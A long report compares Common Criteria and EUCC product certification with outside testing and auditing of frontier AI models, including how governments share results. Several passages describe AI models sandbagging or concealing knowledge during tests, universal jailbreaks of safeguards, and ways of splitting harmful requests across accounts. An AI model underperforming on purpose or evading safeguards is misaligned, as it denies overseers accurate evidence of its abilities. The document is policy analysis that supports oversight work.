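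Recognition makes a missed flaw spread further, so governments need a quick way to warn each other. They had no common one in 2017. According to ENISA, the SOG-IS participants learned from the ROCA vulnerability that they responded to such surprises differently, and their working group began writing a joint procedure for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. The group had not finished it by November 2019.

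### From agreement to EU law

By then the EU had decided to replace the agreement. The Cybersecurity Act, a 2019 regulation, lets the EU set up certification schemes that supersede national ones. The experts in ENISA's *Ad-hoc Working Group 01* helped prepare a successor to SOG-IS, and the agency had a draft in 2020. The European Commission made the new scheme, the EUCC, law through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025.

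The EUCC sorts certificates into two levels according to the search for vulnerabilities, not the EAL.

| EUCC level | Vulnerability analysis | Who may certify | Which products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 or 2 | An accredited body | Any |
| High | AVA_VAN.3 | An accredited body that the national authority has also authorised | Any |
| High | AVA_VAN.4 or 5 | The same, if its authorisation extends to this grade | Those in a technical domain or under a listed Protection Profile, and approved exceptions |

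The EUCC keeps the two technical domains and their documents on attack potential, but uses them differently. Under SOG-IS, a country could issue a certificate at any level for any product, and the others recognised it only up to the limit for that type of product. Germany gave the genugate firewall AVA_VAN.5, for example, and its European partners count that as AVA_VAN.3. Under the EUCC, the restriction applies when the certificate is issued, and the certificate then has the same value in every member state.

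A firewall like genugate would have trouble getting AVA_VAN.5 under these rules. It belongs to neither domain, and the 2024 regulation lists high-grade Protection Profiles only for devices that create electronic signatures remotely. The certification body would have to propose an evaluation method and persuade its national authority that the case was exceptional. The authority would then report the plan to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, where the national authorities sit. The group can give an opinion but cannot veto the plan.

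### Who may issue high-level certificates

Unlike SOG-IS, the EUCC admits commercial certification bodies. Under the Cybersecurity Act, only the national authority can issue certificates at the "high" level, unless it approves each one in advance or delegates the task. A certification body must be authorised before it can do this work. The authority interviews the body's staff and reviews at least one pilot certification, then specifies which types of product the authorisation covers. Laboratories go through a similar test and must show that they can judge how well a product resists skilled attackers. Other countries' authorities can examine the authorisation reports through peer review.

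Each body that issues "high" certificates must also undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. Unlike the SOG-IS version, this assessment is compulsory. If a technical domain is involved, the assessors visit the laboratories and interview the evaluators about the attack methods for that domain, much as Annex G.5 allowed. They grade each shortcoming by severity and report to the European group, which can publish a negative opinion if the body does not correct the shortcomings.

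National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates each year, choosing them by risk. This addresses a weakness of SOG-IS, under which nobody had to re-examine a product after certifying it.

The rules on vulnerabilities seem to respond to ROCA, although the regulation does not mention it. A company that learns of a possible flaw in its certified product must analyse the effects. If the product is a chip used in other certified products, its maker must warn the companies that hold those products' certificates. When the flaw affects the certificate, the company reports to the certification body, and the national authority informs its counterparts in other countries, which can ask whether products certified there have the same problem. The certification body must withdraw the certificate if the company cannot repair a significant flaw. The reports shared between authorities do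 not include details of how to exploit the flaw.

### Countries outside the EU

Countries outside the EU can have their certificates recognised under the EUCC only by concluding an agreement with the EU itself. The conditions are much more demanding than the CCRA's. The country needs a public supervisory authority with powers to investigate and punish, an independent accreditation body, a working procedure for handling vulnerabilities, and legal remedies for complaints. For the "high" level, it also needs a public certification authority and must take part in a mechanism equivalent to peer assessment. Britain was one of the first countries to issue certificates up to EAL7 under SOG-IS, but it would now have to negotiate such an agreement if it wanted to resume.

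No such agreement has replaced the CCRA so far. ENISA calls the present arrangement a short-term solution and says that full mutual recognition does not exist yet. CCRA members still accept EUCC certificates from public bodies, and accept those from private bodies after the additional check by a national authority. In return, EU countries in the CCRA continue to recognise certificates from Korea or the United States under the old rules. That recognition is limited by the CCRA's ceiling, so a Korean smart-card evaluation at EAL5 counts as EAL2 in Germany, while a French one counts in full.

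### The EUCC in late 2026

The change to the EUCC is formally complete. The old national schemes are closed to new certificates, as atsec notes, so the EUCC is the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition in the EU. atsec now has its own certification body, whose certificates SOG-IS would not have covered.

Practice is less settled. In April 2026 European Accreditation, the association of the national bodies that accredit laboratories, held a workshop with ENISA because its members were still not accrediting EUCC laboratories in the same way. Under SOG-IS the participants had to make sure that certification bodies applied the same standard, and now the accreditation bodies also have to agree on how they accredit laboratories.

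The rules also keep changing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the scheme in December 2025, adding provisions on certifying a series of products and on keeping certificates valid when products change. Certification bodies may use the previous edition of the Common Criteria until the end of 2027. The EU is also revising the Cybersecurity Act. Eurosmart (2026), a trade association for the digital security industry, asked in its comments for a plan that puts the riskiest technologies first, and warned against letting broader geopolitical considerations affect technical certification. Chip makers have an interest in both requests, but the warning deserves attention because SOG-IS worked for years by judging a laboratory's competence separately from whether a government liked the supplier.

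### Quick certificates between two countries

France and Germany also made a separate agreement on 23 March 2022, the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (ANSSI, 2022). It covers certificates from a "fixed-time certification process" under two national schemes outside the Common Criteria, the French CSPN and the German BSZ.

A Common Criteria evaluation takes as long as the chosen components require. A fixed-time evaluation has a set time limit, in France usually 25 working days and somewhat more if the product uses cryptography. Evaluators check the product against its security claims and spend much of the time trying to break it. The vendor supplies far less documentation, so the process suits small companies and products that change often.

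Such an evaluation has no EAL, so an assurance ceiling would make little sense for it. Its result also depends heavily on the evaluator, since two laboratories with 25 days each will try different attacks, and one may find a flaw that the other does not reach. France and Germany agreed to recognise each other's certificates even though the results may not be reproducible, probably because they had more than twenty years' experience of each other's laboratories and had both qualified for smart cards at the highest level. Spain's LINCE scheme is similar, but the 2022 agreement covers only the French and German certificates.

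## Comparing a frontier AI assessment with a product evaluation

The fixed-time evaluations that France and Germany recognise are probably the closest thing in IT security to an outside test of a frontier AI model. Both results depend heavily on what the testers think to try in a short time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by 48 researchers, reports that outside assessors of AI models seldom get more than a few weeks and often get only days. A Common Criteria evaluation usually takes longer and follows a much more settled procedure.

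### The two procedures, part by part

The table compares a product evaluation with outside tests of AI models as they stood in January 2026, and with the audits that Brundage and colleagues would like to see.

| Part | Product evaluation | Outside test of an AI model | Proposed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a product, within a boundary that the vendor draws | Usually one model, sometimes before release | The whole company: models, computing hardware and decision-making |
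| Claim tested | The security claims in the Security Target | Often no precise claim; testers measure what the model can do | The company's safety and security claims, plus relevant laws and standards |
| Evaluator | A laboratory under a national certification body | A few non-profits and government institutes | Accredited auditors under an oversight body |
| Evidence | Design documents, tests, attempts to break in and, from EAL4, source code | Mostly the model's answers to queries | Internal records, staff interviews and the model's inner workings |
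| Level | EAL1 to EAL7, with a separate grade for vulnerability analysis | None in general use | AAL-1 to AAL-4 |
| Public report | Security Target and certification report | Varies, sometimes a passing mention by the developer | Summary of scope, level and conclusions |
| Validity | Normally five years, for one version | Usually unstated | Until a stated condition no longer holds |

The two evaluations differ most in whether there is a precise claim to test. genua wrote down its claims before secuvera began, and secuvera tested the firewall against them. AI developers seldom make claims precise enough to check, according to Brundage and colleagues, so outside testers mostly measure what a model can do. Someone then has to decide whether that ability is dangerous, and assessors often don't state the threshold they use.

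In both fields an evaluator can be right about the thing tested and still mislead the reader. Patel's example was a vendor that moves password checking outside the boundary of the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar mistake in AI, which they call an abstraction error. Auditors might check the public version of a model while the company gives a customer a less restricted one. Or the company might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without its safeguards. They therefore want auditors to consider the whole company and be free to widen an audit as they go.

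Supervision differs too. A vendor pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, but a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Nobody does this for AI assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Developers also decide which outsiders may test a model before its release, so assessors may worry that reporting an awkward finding will lose them access to the next model.

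### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a reader can place in an audit.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they can establish | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a system, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Their tests found no glaring problem | Abilities that take skill to draw out, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment |
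| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, safety documents, decision records, staff | The company did what it said in the areas they sampled | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has not hidden a major training run | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
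| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, sites inspected without warning | The company complies even if it has every incentive to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. In an early example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a report in which the AI company Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by about the middle of 2026, given investment in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

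Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. The AAL-1 figure is close to what vendors paid for an EAL4 evaluation in about 2006, without adjusting for inflation.

The AAL scale combines the scope of an assessment with its rigour, which the Common Criteria specify separately in the Security Target and the EAL. As the AAL rises, auditors cover more of the company and take less on trust. A clean AAL-1 audit is therefore weaker than an AAL-2 audit in both scope and rigour, and a reader who knows only the level cannot tell which difference matters more in a given case.

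Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, mainly because auditors at those levels have to show that the company has left nothing out. This is hard because even a small action can have large consequences, such as an employee switching off a safety filter or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could try to account for all the company's computing power to detect any large training run, but this is technically difficult. They would also have to monitor the company continuously, because it can change its systems the day after passing an audit.

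Access is also a problem because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Researchers have run tests inside secure hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. A data centre could also send out a few agreed facts through a data diode, a one-way device of the kind the Dutch scheme certified at EAL7. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they marked both dates as uncertain.

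The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) do not come from the Common Criteria, despite the similarity in name to its Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). The paper never mentions the standard or its EALs, even in a footnote about other uses of the term "AI Assurance Level" and its abbreviation. The distinction between limited and reasonable assurance comes from fields such as financial auditing, and the idea behind AAL-4 comes from the verification of arms control treaties. The paper also draws lessons from aviation, food safety and penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to attack their systems. The nearest link to product evaluation is a reference to a 1998 computer security conference paper on measuring assurance.

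AAL-2 is therefore not the AI version of EAL2. Even the lowest levels differ, because a laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help, while AAL-1 auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues also do not propose a ceiling on the audits that one government should accept from another.

### Depth of assurance and hazard of the subject

EALs and AALs both describe the depth of an evaluation, meaning how much evidence the evaluators examined and how closely. Hazard is separate, and depends on how much harm someone could do with the thing being tested or with the details of the test.

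| | Less hazardous subject | More hazardous subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow test** | An EAL2 evaluation of an office router; a two-week check on whether an AI assistant deletes files by mistake | A two-week test of whether a model gives useful answers about making a pathogen |
| **Deep test** | The EAL7 evaluation of a data diode; a long audit of how a company decides to release its models | Months of cyberattack tests on a model without safeguards; a full evaluation of a secret military cipher |

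The CCRA's ceiling separates the rows of this grid, which differ in depth of evaluation. Members recognise the router's evaluation in full and the data diode's only as EAL2, though neither certificate would help anyone do harm. A government that hesitates to share the results of a biological test is worried about the hazard in the right-hand column. A lower assurance ceiling would not reassure it, because even a quick test can produce a dangerous answer. The CCRA rule that comes closest to dealing with hazard is the exclusion of products with secret certification reports, which applies at every EAL. The EAL2 ceiling is therefore a poor precedent for keeping biological results national, because it concerns the depth of an evaluation rather than the hazard of its results.

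Deeper assessments do tend to produce more dangerous information. Testers who spend months on a model find better ways to draw out its abilities, and an attacker would learn more from their notes than from the log of a quick test. Smart card evaluations raised the same problem, but the European governments simply restricted access to the list of attack methods and went on recognising each other's certificates at high levels.

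### Measuring a power instead of a protection

A firewall evaluation checks how well a product protects against attack. If the laboratory finds a flaw, the vendor can repair it, and the certification body can then publish a clean result that is of little use to an attacker. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model can help someone cause harm. If testers find that a model helps with one step in making a pathogen, the developer can add filters, but the ability usually stays in the model, so an attacker who reads a detailed account of the test learns what to ask for.

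The most realistic tests are also among the most revealing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with an AI model and a control group attempts it with, for example, only web search. The task might be part of a laboratory procedure for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps, and a full report would show which steps it helps with most.

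Even the test questions and answer keys can contain information that nobody should publish. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a report can also do harm just by drawing attention to a way of misusing AI. The Forum therefore suggests three tiers of disclosure.

This makes evidence harder to share than verdicts. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, has published its own reports on its pre-release tests, including one on GPT-5.5. A government that recognises a foreign result needs only the verdict and can leave the evidence with the evaluators, so in principle hazardous evidence is a smaller obstacle to recognition than to joint testing. But the government then has to trust the evaluators more, because it cannot easily ask to see their work.

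Unlike a firewall, an AI model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this as the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. Even for a model that does not sandbag, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on what it can do. A report that testers found no dangerous ability therefore deserves less weight than a report that they found one, and a government would have to know how hard the testers tried before relying on it.

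### Safeguard evaluations as the closer match

Safeguard evaluations have more in common with the evaluation of the genugate firewall, because the developer can repair what the testers find.

The measurements are also similar. European laboratories rate an attack on a smart card by the time, skill and equipment it takes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards in a given field. Where the search found none, the paper gives a statistical lower limit on that cost. Some defences held up well and others failed quickly and cheaply, with large differences between companies and between fields. The paper also contains FAR.AI's minimal standard for safeguards. FAR.AI is an organisation that specialises in such tests.

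There is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are good enough, which is the starting point of GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report of June 2026. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and show how often their safeguards block harmless requests.
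2. They should report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs once they have.
3. They should judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, since a business customer may get a different set from the public.
4. They should specify how the requirements rise as the model becomes more helpful for biological misuse.
5. They should explain how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge.
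6. They should give vetted scientists special access as models become more useful for research.
7. They should supervise those scientists more closely if they relax the restrictions for them.

Much of this would be familiar to a Common Criteria evaluator. The third recommendation resembles the rule that a certificate covers one configuration. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several results into a judgement of whether a deployment can withstand a given type of attacker, much as the AVA_VAN grades do for products. Shared benchmarks are starting to appear, such as *BioTIER* (2026), on how models refuse dangerous biological requests. The fourth recommendation has no real counterpart, because vendors and buyers in IT security choose the assurance level, and the standard doesn't require them to raise it as the product becomes more dangerous to misuse.

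Frontier AI assessments match product evaluations less closely on protections outside the model. Most current tests leave out access controls and user monitoring after release. An attacker could split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. To test whether the company would notice, evaluators need to pose as ordinary customers, which may break the company's terms of use.

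Safeguard results can be hazardous too. *AI Security Leaderboard* points out that terrorists whom one model refuses could look for another that will help them, and a public ranking of weak safeguards would make that search easier. This hazard should be shorter-lived, though, because a developer can fix a weak filter more easily than it can remove knowledge from a model. On balance, the Common Criteria is a better precedent for governments relying on each other's safeguard evaluations than on each other's capability evaluations.

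### No common manual

Brundage and colleagues found no AI equivalent of the Common Criteria and their companion methodology. Assessors assume different attackers, score answers differently and often do not publish their exact prompts. Small differences in set-up can change the result.

NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise argues that a biological test result describes a particular AI system under a particular procedure. The system includes the model and its tools, settings and safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the scoring and the baseline for comparison. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have set up a working group on this problem with experts from China, the EU, Britain and the United States.

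Common reporting rules are more developed than common tests. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on consultation with 23 experts to propose a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. Several evaluators have also written AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside tests. SecureBio, which has adopted it, asks for a version of the model close to the public release and another without safety filters. Rules like these would let a foreign government see how two tests differ, but they would not make the tests the same.

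The lack of an evaluation manual for frontier AI counts against recognition for now. That lack may be temporary, and the Common Criteria community itself spent years arguing about verdicts that depended on the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring this problem by checking whether auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. This would show governments whether differences between tests come from the methods or from the auditors.

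However, a published manual could make AI assessments less reliable. The CCRA gets repeatable results by publishing its tests, and a firewall vendor who prepares for them ends up with a better firewall. But training a model on published test questions may only raise its score or teach it to conceal knowledge. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to train on evaluation material without the auditors' consent. The restricted list of smart-card attacks is a closer precedent here than the public rules for collaborative Protection Profiles (cPPs).

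### Results that age within weeks

The BSI's checksums tie its certificate to one version of genua's source code. Outside testers of an AI system usually have no such check. Companies change the instructions, filters and tools around a model, and when demand is high, providers sometimes substitute a weaker version without telling anyone. Audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues.

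One proposal is to attach conditions to each result, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to downgrade the result automatically when one of them changes. But there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new test. Tools that detect changes from outside by comparing a model's "fingerprints" are at an early stage.

Some findings should last longer than others. The Frontier Model Forum advises repeating safeguard evaluations whenever a developer retrains the model, changes its protections or gives it a new tool. But a finding that a model can help with a cyberattack remains true of the underlying model after the developer adds a new filter. A finding that a model *cannot* help is less durable, because someone may think of a better way to prompt it.

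A certificate valid for five years would make little sense for an AI system that changes every month, but rapid change also strengthens the case for recognition. Repeating a foreign test takes weeks, and the developer may have replaced the model before a second government finishes. Governments that want current information therefore have more reason to use each other's results than buyers of firewalls do.

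### Few countries with developers

Firewall vendors can choose among eighteen countries that issue certificates under the CCRA. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, are all in the United States or Britain. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release. Chinese data-export rules and American limits on some countries' access to AI technology make it harder to arrange such tests across borders.

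A country without a frontier AI developer usually has no special access to models and little leverage to get it, so, like the CCRA's certificate-consuming members, it has a strong reason to accept someone else's result. But it has few sources to choose from. A buyer who distrusts one country's evaluation of a firewall may find another scheme that has evaluated it, whereas a government worried about an unreleased American model may have only an American or British result. The host government may also have an interest in the developer's success, or want to keep a useful offensive ability secret. Because few countries host developers, one-way reliance is more likely and harder to check.

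### Decisions about release

A Common Criteria certificate mainly helps an agency decide what to buy. A ministry that distrusts the certificate can choose another firewall, and a bad choice mostly harms the ministry and those who depend on it. NTI notes that AI developers use the results of biological tests on their models to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change their release plans. A mistake here can harm people who are not customers.

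SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how unprepared governments were for this role. Anthropic first gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong cyber-offensive abilities so they could find and fix exposed systems. Two months later it released another model, Fable, to the public. Officials feared that attackers would get round its safeguards, and they improvised by raising their concerns informally. SecureBio argues that even the successful early access depended on one company's choice.

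Higher stakes give a government reason to want its own test. But refusing to recognise a foreign AI assessment protects a country less than refusing a foreign product certificate would, because people there may be able to use the model anyway, and attackers abroad can use it against them. Testers also have little time before a model's release, while a purchaser can often wait for a second evaluation of a product.

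AI audits could also guide purchasing. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require them when buying AI services, above all for health and defence. An audit used this way would do much the same job as a certificate. Purchasing rules alone, however, would not reach the developers that sell nothing to governments.

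## How governments use one another's AI tests

As of December 2026, no public agreement commits a government to recognise another's assessment of a frontier AI model, that is, to give it the same weight as its own. Governments test models together, compare methods and share information, but each decides how much weight to give another's results. Intelligence agencies may have unannounced arrangements.

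| Arrangement | Type | What another government gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by the American and British institutes | Joint testing | Results that its own staff helped to produce |
| Exercises of the international network of AI institutes | Joint testing, mainly of methods | Practice in testing and published comparisons |
| British–Canadian partnership, renewed in October 2026 | Information sharing, possibly coordinated tests later | Information, some of it through intelligence channels |
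| American tests under agreements with developers | National testing | No public promise of results |
| Britain's offer of its institute's expertise to other countries | Probably voluntary reliance | British help, on terms not yet public |
| Article 39 of the EU's AI Act | Formal recognition of foreign assessment bodies | Nothing on frontier models |

### Britain and the United States

In April 2024 the US and UK governments agreed to collaborate on research and run at least one joint safety test, according to The Verge's *US and UK will work together to test AI models*. Britain's institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST.

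The institutes soon did more than the agreement required. In late 2024 they published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development.

In July 2026 the institutes tested how well a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, could carry out cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, one week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before it was due to make the weights available for download. The institutes used two main tests.

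ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model scores points for the stages it reaches in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

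The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

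The report describes several limits. The simulated network has no defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run, so the estimate of the model's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, as is usual in capability tests.

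A third government learns more from this report than from the BSI's few paragraphs on the attempts to break into the genugate firewall. It gets scores, the number of attempts and a description of the tasks. But the two institutes present the work as a single effort and do not say who ran which test, so an outsider cannot tell whether either checked the other's runs. Some governments may also suspect bias, since American developers compete with Moonshot and the report's first finding is that the Chinese model trails the leaders. Those governments could repeat the ExploitBench part themselves.

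### Permission to test before release

UK AISI can test a publicly available model without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test one before release and has no legal power to demand access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute depends on the goodwill of developers, most of which are American. They credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which gives developers some reason to cooperate.

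In September 2026 the American government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI and offered it only to a group of American organisations.

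Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Neither stated reason concerned the quality of British testing.

The policy seems to have changed about two weeks later. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access. Neither the White House nor the two companies had commented when The Straits Times carried the story (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still wrote that the institute's access had been under threat.

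None of these accounts mentions the United States offering to share its own results in place of a British test, or Britain asking for them. The dispute was entirely about who could examine the models and when. The CCRA deals with a different problem, because firewall vendors normally want foreign recognition. Here the developer's own government had a reason to keep the models from foreign testers for a time.

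### Classified tests and unpublished rules

The United States does its own testing, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under agreements with individual developers. The first agreements, in 2024, were with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were added on 5 May 2026. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the current administration's directives. CAISI is now the government's main contact with industry for such testing.

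There is little evidence of classified testing. The Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reports that CAISI will evaluate the three companies' models in classified environments. The article's byline names an AI model, so it deserves less weight than an official document. The claim is still plausible, because the AI Security Institute said in its first year that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and the paths they might take. The Institute also considered the ability to use such information an advantage of government testers over private ones.

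Public accounts of the American agreements do not mention any foreign government that receives the results. The rules are also partly secret. In August 2026 the White House finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official gave no details of the measures or of how the government would report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An ally that wanted to rely on these tests would not know what they measure unless American officials told it privately.

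Close allies have private channels. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 AI security partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises more information sharing, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The two governments will also regularly exchange views on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

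The partnership is mostly information sharing, but one passage comes closer to the language of the CCRA. Britain and Canada plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". These are presumably practices such as how a company protects its models from theft. A company that met such a standard in Britain might not have to prove it again in Canada. The passage does not commit either government to accept the other's findings on what a particular model can do.

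### The international network and its exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego a year later, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China is not a member.

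Members have completed at least three joint exercises.

| Exercise | What they tested | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States |
| Published February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom as leaders; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea |
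| Published July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | The same nine members, with the same leaders |

The first exercise was the closest of the three to a controlled comparison of testers. Three institutes ran the same model on the same public benchmarks, and their experts met every week. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, each team recorded choices such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. The teams also ran the tests on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company) and Britain's Inspect, so they could discuss how much such choices changed the results. A similar exercise with firewalls could have been very useful to IT security schemes.

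However, school mathematics is very different from the abilities that worry governments. The institutes also chose a model that anyone could download, so they did not have to decide who could see a confidential system or its results. The exercise shows that three institutes could run the same test and explain the differences in their results, but not whether they would agree about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

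The later exercises dealt more directly with safety. The earlier of the two, described in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), tested whether models obey their safety rules in languages other than English, which matters to any country whose citizens will use the models in another language. The other, described in the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), covered three subjects, of which cybersecurity overlaps most with dangerous-capability evaluation. The stated aim of both was to improve shared testing methods. The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise, although it remains a member of the network.

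### What the shared guidance leaves out

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains to outside evaluators how to choose a benchmark, design the procedure, run the test and find errors in it. It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

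The only guidance that the members have agreed on excludes tests of safeguards, AI agents and expert-level skills, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and the interpretation of results. It therefore leaves out most of the evidence a government would want about dangerous capabilities.

Automated tests are also the weakest basis for a strong conclusion. In 2024 the British institute described a plan for three tiers of testing. Automated tests would come first, taking one to two weeks including reporting. Worrying results would lead to manual testing by specialists and then, if necessary, to several weeks of expert attacks on the model and possibly a study with human participants. The institute warned against making strong claims from the automated tests alone. Members have so far agreed on how to run the automated tests, which are the quickest tier.

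Even within that tier, the guidance allows tests to differ. It calls for answers always to be scored the same way, but evaluators may prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. This makes sense for measuring capabilities, but the result depends partly on the evaluator's skill. The guidance recommends recording every change, which would at least let a foreign reader see how hard the evaluators tried to find out what each model can do.

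A foreign reader might not get the full record, however. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that Canada's institute has written in favour of "selective disclosure". Evaluators would publish their purpose and methods but withhold chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test material and details of successful attacks on safeguards, to prevent misuse and keep the questions out of training data. The network plans to write its next guidance on AI agents.

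### Foreign assessments under EU law

The EU's AI Act has a rule on assessments made elsewhere, but it is in the part of the law on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or biometric identification. Providers must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Most can do this themselves, but some need an independent "notified body", an organisation that an EU country has approved for the task.

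Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the organisation meets the EU's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127 encourages the European Commission to seek mutual recognition agreements with other countries. Like the EU's Common Criteria scheme, the Act makes recognition depend on an agreement with the EU as a whole.

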